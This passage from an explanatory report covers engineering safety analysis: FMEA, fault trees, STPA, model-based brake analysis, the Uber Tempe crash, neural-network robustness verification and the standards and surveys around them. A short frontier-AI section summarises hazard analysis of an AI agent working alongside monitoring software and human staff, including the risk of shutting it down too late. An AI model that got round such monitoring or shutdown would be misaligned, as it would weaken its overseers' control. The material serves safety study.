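The computed trees for the second and third designs were identical, which suggests that the cheaper control system is just as safe if its two channels fail independently, as the model assumes. Putting both channels in one unit makes that assumption less certain. Bozzano and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a location could, in very rare situations, make both channels fail together, but they left this for a separate analysis of which components are installed near each other.

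Researchers from Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), the Italian research institute that developed the tools, wrote the study, so it was not an independent trial. According to FBK Magazine, Boeing funded the project to demonstrate that the techniques were useful. Wilkinson and colleagues, led by Honeywell engineers, later applied the same tools to the brake system, using fault descriptions supplied by FBK. They found the approach promising but considered the brakes a relatively simple aircraft function and wanted tests on more complex ones.

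### STPA on a related brake system

In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Leveson's group applied STPA to a simpler wheel brake system from ARP4761, the aviation industry's safety assessment guide. In its 2014 report on the same example, the group found that STPA identified hazards the guide's process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. Fabre (2014) reproduces the report's conclusion in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*.

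*A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) compares ARP4761 with STPA. ARP4761 treats pilots mainly as people who can limit the harm from a hardware failure, and does not analyse their errors. It leaves software out of the failure calculations and relies on a rigorous development process instead. STPA analyses both pilots and software, and produces requirements for what the software must do.

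One weakness of the comparison is that the guide's example exists to teach a process, and a real project team might have found more. As in several of the earlier trials, the people who ran the comparison had also developed STPA. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, an online discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) considered redoing a worked example a standard way to compare methods but was wary of generalizing from it. He still agreed that engineers have to do better than the traditional methods.

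Automating the fault tree would not remove the gap that Leveson's group described. In the FBK and Boeing model, the pedals are inputs, and none of the listed faults is a pilot's mistake. A control unit can send a wrong signal, but the model doesn't include the reasons its software would do so. Wilkinson and colleagues, who include Leveson, suggest using STPA to identify the hazards and then making each one the top event of a computed fault tree. They describe model-based safety analysis as closer to reliability analysis than to safety analysis, because it mainly calculates how component failures combine. This fairly describes its usual use, but engineers can also include events that aren't failures, as they did with calibration in the tank model.

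### Faults missing from the model

A complete list of cut sets covers only the faults in the model. The brake system's isolation valve stops the accumulator's pressure from flowing back towards the pump. Bozzano and colleagues modelled fluid as flowing in one direction only, so they removed the valve. If the real valve stuck open, the aircraft might lose its emergency braking pressure, but this fault can't appear in any of the 3,089 trees. They also gave the accumulator an unlimited supply of pressure, so the model can't represent pilots using it up.

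Wilkinson and colleagues found other omissions, including leaks downstream of the hydraulic fuses. They worried that engineers reviewing so much output might overlook a simple gap in the model and miss the most important failures.

Some real failures would be hard to put on any list of faults. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an aircraft in which a cooling fan for the electronics acted as an air conditioner, causing condensation that short-circuited all the flight control processors. A model of the electronics would normally have no connection between the fan and a short circuit. Sharvia and colleagues say more generally that models extended from a design are poor at covering unintended interactions between seemingly unrelated components. In the tank example, a technician might disconnect a sensor without notifying the controller. The tool would find every cut set containing that mistake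 only after someone had added the mistake to the model.

### Reviewing the results and keeping them current

Computed fault trees can also be hard to read. Many tools produce a flat tree, in which the top event sits directly above a list of minimal cut sets. For loss of braking on the left side of the aircraft, Bozzano and colleagues found 46,287 combinations of four faults. Such a list is too long to review line by line, and it doesn't show how a fault in one component affects the next.

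Bozzano and colleagues also produced layered trees from the requirements on each component. These trees show which component's requirement fails at each level, and computing them took only a few minutes. However, they can include combinations of failures that don't cause the top event. This errs on the safe side, but the researchers had no way to measure how many extra combinations the trees contained.

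Flattening a tree also removes information that investigators might need after an accident. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies a formal definition of cause, based on what would have happened if some events had been different. Under this definition, every event in a minimal cut set can be a cause. In some trees, an event outside every minimal cut set can also be a cause, because causation depends partly on how the gates connect. An investigator with only the flat list could therefore overlook that event.

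The model also has to keep matching the design as the design changes. Cimatti (2021) points out in *Modern Formal Methods for Design and Verification* that tools such as xSAP generate the faulty model from the normal one, so the two match by construction. The normal model may still not match the equipment. The risk of a mismatch is greater when engineers maintain a separate safety model or write failure logic by hand. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an early AADL analysis in which an engineer could declare two components to be parallel backups even though the design connected them in series, and the tool might not detect the contradiction.

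If engineers keep the model current, they can repeat the analysis with little effort after a change. The second and third brake designs used identical models for their basic components, so the researchers only had to change how those components fitted together. One action in the tank's FMEA was to fit a relay that springs open when the controller's signal stops. After an engineer changed the relay's behaviour in the model and reran the search, a controller that stopped sending signals would no longer be listed as a single point of failure. A controller that failed with its signal still on would still be listed, if someone had included it as a separate fault.

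## Components that learn from data

Suppose the tank's owner replaces the two level sensors with a camera and a neural network that decides from each picture whether the tank is full. An engineer can add the camera to a safety model by including its ordinary faults, such as a broken cable. The network is harder to add because nobody wrote the rules it follows. It is a large formula containing numbers called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the formula's outputs match most of a set of labelled examples.

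This causes problems for every method described so far. FMEA needs parts with known failure modes, but a single parameter has no function of its own. A fault tree needs a probability for "network misses a full tank", but that probability depends on the images and might be one in a million in daylight and one in three when steam covers the lens. An STPA team can easily name the unsafe command, "keep pumping when the tank is full", but can't trace its cause through thousands of parameters. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can define a full tank as a condition on pixels. Specification is even harder on a road, where "pedestrian" has to include a child in a costume, a man carrying a door and a woman pushing a bicycle, and no one can write a complete list.

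A neural network's measured accuracy applies only to images like those it was tested on. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a network trained on German road signs that classified 96% of German test images correctly. Although nothing in the network had broken, its accuracy was only 88% on Belgian images and 82% on Chinese ones, even after its developers had removed the types of sign that Germany doesn't use.

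### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It never labelled her as a pedestrian:

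| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
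| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. The sensors had detected her moving across the road, but the software could not use that movement to predict that she would keep crossing. The designers had also not accounted for jaywalkers, so even with a correct label, the system would not have predicted a crossing until it had tracked her for a while.

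Uber limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly it could increase braking. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour, so it had to start braking roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. The system recognized the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. It then waited one second before braking, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then a collision was unavoidable, and the designers had programmed the system to slow gradually and sound an alert in that case instead of braking hard. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

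The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. A fault tree for this crash would have an AND gate joining "system does not brake for pedestrian" to "operator does not intervene". An analyst who treated the two events as independent would have underestimated the risk, since people tend to pay less attention to automation that usually works.

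Machine learning explains only part of the accident. The unstable labels are typical of a learned component, but the discarded history and the one-second delay were ordinary design decisions, which the older methods can deal with. STPA's prompt about commands given too late applies directly to the delay. A model checker could have helped with the discarded history. If an engineer had let the label change freely at every step, the tool would have found a sequence in which an object crosses the whole road while the software keeps predicting that it will stay still. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history when a label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

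### Hazards without a failure

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards of this kind. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with ISO 26262, which addresses risks from system failures. ISO 21448 addresses risks that arise without a failure, from gaps in the specification, limits on performance, or foreseeable misuse. The Tempe crash involved all three: the system had no provision for jaywalkers, its object labels were unstable, and the operator was looking at a phone.

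Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that expose a weakness in the system. In the Tempe crash, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The engineers can then improve the system, restrict where it drives, or show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

They also have to search for dangerous scenes that nobody has thought of, and driving around is a slow way to find them. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if the software had never changed, 50,000 trips without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the system kills someone less than once in about 17,000 trips, and a car at that limit would be far too dangerous to sell. Jaywalkers were also a known hazard, which Uber's operators had met on the road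 and been trained to expect.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It requires engineers to specify, check and maintain training and test data much as they would a part. This is sensible because the closest equivalent to a design fault in a neural network is often a gap in its data, such as a missing kind of pedestrian. But the standard doesn't establish how many kinds of pedestrian there are, so following it can't show that the data covers them all.

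Teams can adapt FMEA by listing errors in the network's output instead of broken parts. Here is how such a table might have looked for Uber's 2018 design, with the effects taken from the NTSB's account:

| Error in the output | Effect on the car |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian labelled "other" | Predicts that she will stay still, and ignores her unless she is already in its path |
| Pedestrian labelled "bicycle" | May predict that she will travel along the lane |
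| Label keeps changing | Discards the record of her movement each time |
| Hazard reported where there is none | May brake violently for nothing, hence the one-second delay |

A table like this could have exposed the problem before anyone was hurt, because wrong and unstable labels are obvious errors to list. But to fill in the occurrence column, the team would have to estimate how often the car meets scenes that cause each error, because it can't get those figures from a catalogue of failure rates.

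Fault trees can include such scenes. Neurohr and colleagues consider fault trees most effective for systems that are mainly hardware, but mention extensions for the hazards covered by ISO 21448. An analyst can use an AND gate to join a weakness, such as "labels are unstable for people with bicycles", to a triggering condition, such as "person with bicycle crosses ahead". The weakness is treated as always present, so the probability depends on how often the triggering condition occurs in traffic. As in other fault trees, the analyst cannot simply assume that conditions are independent, because darkness, dark clothes and tired drivers tend to occur together.

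### Local robustness and a network with two neurons

Although nobody can specify "pedestrian", engineers can specify that a small change to a picture should not change the answer. This property is called *local robustness*. Let x₀ be a picture, written as a list of pixel values, and let f(x) be the network's label for picture x. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most ε.

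Testing can't establish this, because even a small picture has too many possible variations. Verification tools calculate limits on the network's output for all of them at once. This technique, called bound propagation, is abstract interpretation applied to a neural network.

Suppose the tank's network takes only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the brightness of two patches of the picture on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and an output y:

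h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.75.

The answer is "full" if y is positive. For a picture with both patches at 0.5, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 0.25, so the answer is "full". To check the radius ε = 0.1, the tool has to cover every pair of inputs between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₁ is too. The difference is between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.2. The output y is then at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15. This bound is inconclusive, because a negative output would mean "not full". It is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single picture produces both.

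Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. Over this range, h₂ is never above the straight line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting that line for h₂ gives

y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85,

which is at least −0.05 when both inputs are at least 0.4. That is closer but still inconclusive.

The tool therefore splits the problem at the point where h₂ switches on. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05. Since y is positive in both cases, the tool has proved local robustness for ε = 0.1. The property is false for ε = 0.2 because if both patches darken to 0.3, y is −0.15 and the network no longer classifies the tank as full.

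Splitting takes the most computation. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 could give 2³⁰⁰. A tool relies on good bounds to rule out most of these without checking each one.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In July 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It uses linear bound propagation with splitting, as in the example, and runs on graphics processors. These are some of its results, with network sizes from Ladner and colleagues:

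| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Settings for an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

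When researchers first published the aircraft tasks, some took days and some never finished, but in 2026 three tools each solved all 186 within the limit of about two minutes per task. The photograph tasks are harder than average because their designers left out pictures for which a basic method could already produce a proof. Leading language models are at least a thousand times larger than the largest network in the competition, which had 138 million parameters.

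A task counts as settled even when the property is shown to be false. The winner disproved 1,182 properties, more than a third of those it settled. In the sentence tasks, which concern medical questions and people asking whether they are talking to a robot, the property was false 61% of the time.

Training a network to be provably robust makes it less accurate. On one set of small photographs in ten categories, such a network classified 84% correctly, and the tools could prove robustness for 66% at a radius of 2/255 (two brightness levels out of 255). At a radius of 8/255, a network trained for provable robustness classified 57% correctly, and the tools could prove robustness for 35%. A car maker would have to decide whether provable robustness is worth the loss of accuracy.

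Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result. Vibecheck, which came second and settled 3,108 tasks, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Rounding causes a further difficulty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that violated a property on one kind of computer but not on another. The organizers of the 2026 competition therefore checked every counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes the scoring consistent, but many tools still assume exact arithmetic, whereas the processor in a car rounds its results.

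### How far this is from road safety

Local robustness means that a network gives the same answer for similar inputs, even if that answer is wrong. If the network labels a picture of a pedestrian as a bicycle, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake for every similar picture. Such proofs would not have helped with most of what happened in Tempe, where the problems were an unusual scene, a series of changing labels and the software that used them.

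The proofs also cover only tiny distances. In one set of tasks in the competition, a camera moves while a network identifies an object indoors. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but they cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 44 miles per hour travels in half a microsecond. Each proof also starts from one particular picture, which a car's camera will hardly ever take again on the road.

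Proofs are more informative when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The network that advises aircraft has five inputs describing the encounter, so engineers can write a rule for a whole region of possible encounters. Another set of tasks is to check whether a learned safety certificate holds for every state of a simple machine with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, proving that the certificate holds in six and disproving it in six. These results are much closer to what a safety engineer wants, but they apply to the real system only if its inputs are measured correctly, and in a car another network usually measures them.

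### A simple monitor around a learned controller

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by not relying on the learned component for safety. In the Simplex architecture, also called run-time assurance, a learned controller runs the system while a simple monitor checks its commands. If a command could lead to a state from which a safe stop is impossible, the monitor switches to a basic fallback controller. Engineers then have to prove that the fallback keeps the system safe starting from any state in which it might take over, and that the monitor always switches in time.

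Suppose a learned controller varies the speed of the tank's pump to save energy, the level never rises faster than 6 centimetres a second, and the flow takes at most 3 seconds to stop. If the monitor cuts the power when the liquid reaches the sensors, 20 centimetres below the rim, the level can rise at most another 18 centimetres. The tank therefore can't overflow, whatever the learned controller does, and the proof doesn't involve the network. It does require a working sensor, so the rule about calibrating one sensor at a time now applies to the monitor.

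For a car, a simple monitor could allow a speed v only if

d > vτ + v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, τ is the reaction time and b is the braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, d must be more than 39 metres. The arithmetic is easy to verify. Measuring d is not, because the monitor has to perceive the obstacle. If it gets d from the same network as the main controller, one mistake defeats both, which is a common-cause failure.

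The monitor has an easier perception task because it only has to detect that something solid is there. Uber's system had detected an object more than five seconds before impact and failed mainly to classify it correctly. But the pedestrian entered the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away, which is roughly the distance it needed to stop under immediate full braking. A monitor that ignored movement would therefore have had no margin, while one that braked for anybody near the road, in case they stepped into it, would brake constantly in a city.

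The Volvo already had something similar, an automatic emergency braking system that worked independently of Uber's software. Nobody had formally verified it, and it needed to recognize pedestrians, but it was a second layer. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. According to the NTSB, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the system might have avoided fewer collisions in practice. In a British closed-track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

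Braking isn't always a safe fallback either. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking, but a monitor that brakes too readily would cause more collisions of this kind. An aircraft can't simply stop, so its fallback has to be able to fly the aircraft.

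### Frontier AI

The most capable general-purpose AI models raise the same problems on a larger scale, since nobody can list everything they might do. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that the developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. The analysis treats the model as one controller among several, alongside monitoring software and human staff, so it doesn't require an explanation of what happens inside the model.

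Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommends it as a complement to tests of what models can do. That is plausible, because many of the hazards lie outside the model, such as a team shutting a system down too late. But this was one analyst's demonstration, and no second team applied another method to the same system, so it can't show how much STPA adds. Mylius also suggests that language models could do more of the analysis. A company that tried this would need to check that the model doing the analysis doesn't overlook the same things as the model being analysed.

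A more ambitious proposal is to require mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes three components: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule it out. In the tank example, the world model describes how fast the liquid rises, and the specification is that the liquid must not pass the rim.

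Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols and can be no better than the model that connects them to the world. Engineers have good models of tanks and electricity grids but nothing comparable for how a new molecule affects a human body or how a crowd reacts to a message. Even if they had such a model, they often couldn't measure the starting conditions well enough to use it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the world model, so they and Dickson disagree mostly about how good such models can become and how soon.

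Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since backed the idea with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. AI-written proofs have made the verifier much more feasible than it looked in 2024, but they don't resolve Dickson's objection about the world model. The proposal is therefore most promising for systems such as power grids, where the physics is well understood and an unverified AI can suggest actions that a verified check accepts or rejects.

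## What standards require and what practitioners report

Engineers who lose faith in FMEA can't simply stop using it, because a company has to satisfy regulators and customers to sell an aircraft, car, signalling system or reactor. It usually does so by following a standard that lists acceptable methods, which helps explain why FMEA and fault trees remain so common. The standards don't show whether engineers think these methods work, but researchers have tried to find out through surveys and interviews.

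### Aviation

European and US rules for large airliners set two conditions that suit FMEA and fault trees. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any condition that could cause one must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as at most about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. An FMEA helps engineers find single failures that could cause a catastrophe, and a fault tree gives them a probability to compare with the limit.

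ARP4761A, the December 2023 edition of the aviation industry's safety assessment guide, describes a process in which engineers first rate the severity of each failure condition in a functional hazard assessment. For the serious conditions, they use fault trees, or alternatives such as Markov models, to work out how failures combine, and FMEAs to supply the failure rates. This edition adds guidance on model-based safety analysis, so a company can now cite the guide when it computes cut sets from a model instead of drawing the fault tree by hand. A company may propose another method, but it must convince the regulator that the method is good enough.

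Software has a separate standard, DO-178C (2011). Each program gets a level from A to E according to the worst condition it could contribute to, and the level determines how much evidence the developers must produce. They don't have to carry out an FMEA of the program, but they must tell the people assessing the safety of the whole system about any "derived" requirement, meaning one that doesn't trace back to a higher-level requirement. If the tank's programmers had added the calibration exception themselves, it would have been a derived requirement, and a safety engineer would have had a reason to ask what happens when both sensors are under calibration.

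DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C, allows developers to use formal methods in place of many reviews and some tests. An analysis qualifies only if it is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true. Developers must justify their assumptions. To drop tests, they must also show by other means that their requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. They still have to run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about a program doesn't show how the hardware will behave.

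A proof can replace some of an aircraft company's testing, but not its FMEA or fault trees. Those are part of the safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems, which is done before the software standard is applied and determines the software's level.

### Cars, general industry and railways

IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. ISO 26262 (2018) adapts it for cars. Railways have their own software standard, EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50128 each have four levels of safety requirement and grade techniques by level. These are the grades for formal proof or formal verification of software:

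| Standard | Lowest level | Second level | Third level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| ISO 26262 | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| EN 50128 | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

All three standards grade testing at least as highly as proof at every level. A project that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why, but this is fairly weak pressure. Under EN 50128, even a project at the highest railway level could choose static analysis instead of formal proof, but it still had to test the program. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) noted in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* that standards did not strictly require formal methods even for the most critical systems.

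The standards support FMEA and fault trees more strongly. For the design of a car system, ISO 26262 highly recommends a bottom-up analysis, such as FMEA, at every safety integrity level, and a top-down analysis, such as a fault tree, at the two highest. At the highest level, the hardware must also have a rate of dangerous random failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour. To show this, a car maker needs failure rates for its chips and sensors, which suppliers typically provide in an FMEDA. IEC 61508 also calls for an FMEA to calculate the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests catch. For railway signalling, EN 50129 (2018) recommends both fault trees and FMECA.

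These numerical targets make the older methods hard to replace. If a supplier sent a proof instead of an FMEDA, its customer would lack the failure rates needed for its own calculation. The newer ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a failure, supplements this work.

### Nuclear power

U.S. regulations incorporate IEEE 603, which requires a reactor's protection system to keep working after any single failure. Engineers commonly use an FMEA to show that a design meets this requirement. Companies that want to build a new reactor must also describe the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which consists largely of fault trees and event trees.

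For the most important software in nuclear plants, the international standard IEC 60880 treats formal methods as an optional aid. The NRC's staff also saw no sound technical basis for requiring any particular software FMEA. FMEA is therefore well established for analyzing nuclear hardware but not the software that runs on it.

In all these industries, engineers use FMEA and fault trees to analyse the system and its hardware. When they use formal methods, it is to check the software. Companies that adopt formal proof usually keep the older analyses too. This largely explains why the older methods survive, but their survival isn't evidence that they find the hazards that matter. Standards committees also have practical reasons to keep a familiar method, since changing it would force every supplier to retrain staff and redo documents.

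### A survey of safety practitioners

Gleirscher and Nyokabi, whose review of accident reports appeared earlier, surveyed safety practitioners online about their methods from July to September 2017. They advertised the survey in LinkedIn groups, on mailing lists, on Twitter and in other forums, and personally invited more than 20 people. The start page received 565 views, 124 people answered at least part of the questionnaire, and 93 finished it. In the channels whose membership they knew, between 0.1% and 5% of members responded. Some forums deleted the invitation or expelled the person who posted it.

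Of the 124 respondents, 54 had worked in aerospace and 51 on cars or other transport, with some in both groups. Their experience ranged from less than three years to more than 25. Ninety were familiar with FMEA or its variants and 78 with fault trees, but only 16 with STPA and related methods. Recruitment may have widened this gap, because several of the LinkedIn groups were about standards such as DO-178 and ISO 26262, whose users need to know FMEA and fault trees.

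The questions covered sources of knowledge, obstacles to safety work, the adequacy of methods, cooperation with security engineers, and how colleagues regard safety. Of 97 respondents, 89 rated experience from earlier safety projects as having high or very high value for safety decisions, and 80 of 95 rated expert opinion that way. Relying on experience is sensible for the tenth version of a brake system but worrying for a new kind of robot, which has no earlier projects to draw on.

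Of 96 respondents, 56 thought that inexperienced safety engineers had a high negative impact on safety work, while only 34 thought the same of vague standards. This fits the view that FMEA and fault trees work if people apply them well, but doesn't test it. Some respondents described the opposite risk, that following the standard becomes the goal. One complained of a "transfer of concern from assessment to compliance", and 30 of 95 reported that people in their field viewed safety as a tedious mandated task.

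The survey offers little support for Leveson's complaint that engineers confuse safety with reliability. Of the 95 respondents with an opinion, 85 rejected the idea that a lack of failures reduces the need for safety activities. But the survey asked about beliefs and didn't examine the respondents' analyses. People can know the difference and still work mainly from lists of broken parts, because that is what their worksheet contains.

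### Have FMEA and fault trees become too difficult?

One statement in the survey came very close to the central question about the older methods. Respondents had to say how far they agreed that conventional techniques, such as FMEA and fault trees, had become too difficult to apply to complex new technology. Five people chose "do not know", and the other 97 answered as follows:

| Answer | Number | Share |
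|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 3 | 3% |
| Disagree | 28 | 29% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 18 | 19% |
| Agree | 37 | 38% |
| Strongly agree | 11 | 11% |

Gleirscher and Nyokabi had decided in advance to count the statement as supported only if the median answer was "agree" or "strongly agree". When the 97 answers are ranked from disagreement to agreement, the median is the 49th, which was the last of the "neither" answers. They therefore reported no clear consensus. If one of the 18 undecided people had agreed instead, the median would have been "agree", reversing the result of this part of their test.

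The full distribution is more informative than the median. Among people who took a side, 48 agreed and 31 disagreed, a modest lean towards "too difficult". If opinion in the profession were evenly split and these 79 people were a random sample, a gap at least this wide would occur about 7% of the time. But the sample wasn't random, and the questionnaire may have attracted more people who are unhappy with their methods, or more people with a professional attachment to FMEA.

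The researchers also found no significant difference between respondents who used car standards and those who used aerospace standards, or between engineers and researchers. With so few people in each group, these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, an earlier version of the paper, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) wrote that they should have asked how adequate the methods were instead of whether people agreed with their statement that the methods had become too difficult. They also thought that several questions would have given a more reliable answer than one, and later suggested asking about each technique separately.

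Their doubt is justified, because difficulty is not the same as inadequacy. A team could complete an FMEA of the tank's camera and neural network in an afternoon and learn very little from it. Another team might find that a fault tree of an aircraft's brakes takes a great deal of work but is well worth having. The statement also combined FMEA with fault trees, so respondents who thought only one of them had become too difficult had no good way to answer.

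### Adequate for which systems?

Another question did ask about adequacy. Respondents rated how well the applicable "standards and methods" ensured safety in seven fields, which the researchers had chosen because they were changing quickly or because engineers did not yet understand them well. Between 22 and 36 people answered "do not know" for each field. The rest gave these ratings:

| Field | Not adequate | Slightly adequate | Adequate | Very adequate | Not or only slightly adequate |
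|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 48 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 90% |
| Self-adaptive systems | 31 | 26 | 11 | 0 | 84% |
| Automated driving | 30 | 33 | 13 | 3 | 80% |
| Distributed networked systems | 31 | 27 | 16 | 1 | 77% |
| Drones | 28 | 21 | 17 | 1 | 73% |
| Automated air traffic control | 10 | 26 | 30 | 6 | 50% |
| Medical and healthcare | 7 | 25 | 27 | 5 | 50% |

In every field, at least half of the respondents with an opinion chose one of the two lowest ratings, "not adequate" or "slightly adequate". If "slightly adequate" means "not good enough", all of these respondents were dissatisfied. If only "not adequate" counts as dissatisfied, the share was 61% for AI and machine learning, but only 14% for air traffic control and 11% for medicine.

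These ratings seem to conflict with the undecided median on difficulty, as Gleirscher and Nyokabi acknowledged. Much of the conflict probably comes from the questions. One was about whether two techniques were too hard to apply, and the other was about whether all the applicable methods and standards together were good enough. A respondent with no complaint about fault trees could have rated automated driving poorly because no suitable standard existed yet. The difficulty question also had a neutral option, which 18 people chose, while the adequacy question did not, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side or answer "do not know". One different answer would have changed the difficulty result, so there may not be much conflict to explain.

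The differences between fields are the most useful part of this result because they show that people weren't uniformly pessimistic. The same people gave air traffic control much better ratings than machine learning. Their ratings match the technical problems described earlier, since the older methods have the most trouble with components whose rules nobody wrote.

The ratings are also nine years old. In 2017, neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 had appeared, and automated cars were mostly prototypes. Practitioners today would be judging more standards against more capable systems, so their ratings could be higher or lower. Gleirscher and Nyokabi warned in the earlier version of their paper that their sample couldn't support confident general conclusions, because the profession was probably 100 to 1,000 times larger. A larger sample would reduce random error but wouldn't correct for bias in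 who chooses to reply.

### Do formal methods help?

The same survey asked respondents to estimate the positive impact of formal methods on safety activities and system safety. Only 58 people gave a rating. Three chose "no impact", 15 low, 23 medium and 17 high, so the median was medium. Many others answered the surrounding questions but skipped this one, perhaps because they had never used formal methods.

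This survey is weak evidence that formal methods make systems safer. Its scale ran from no impact to high impact, so respondents couldn't say that formal methods waste time or create false confidence. Gleirscher and Nyokabi didn't collect enough information to separate people who had used formal methods from people who had only heard good things about them. They also cautioned that respondents' opinions are not the same as the methods' actual effectiveness. Measuring effectiveness would require comparing similar projects with and without formal methods and counting the faults or accidents.

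Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed a group of software engineers and researchers who knew more about the subject. Between August 2017 and March 2019, they collected 216 responses, again through online forums and personal invitations, an estimated response rate of 1% to 2%. About half of the respondents had applied formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants, and 72% had used them in universities as researchers, lecturers or students.

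The respondents wanted to use formal methods more. Of the 36 who had never applied them in any industry, 26 intended to start, while nine who had applied them intended to stop. In every specific industry on the list, more people planned to use formal methods than had done so before. The increase came from people in industrial roles, while use in teaching and research looked stable. The increase was also clearer for techniques that check systems than for those that specify them. For most specification techniques, about as many people planned to use them less as planned to use them more.

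Stated intentions do not reliably predict what people will do, particularly when respondents have volunteered for a questionnaire about formal methods. Respondents with more experience of a technique were more likely to want to use it again. This might mean that people come to value formal methods once they know them, or that people who disliked them gave up early and never saw the survey. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following the same engineers for several years.

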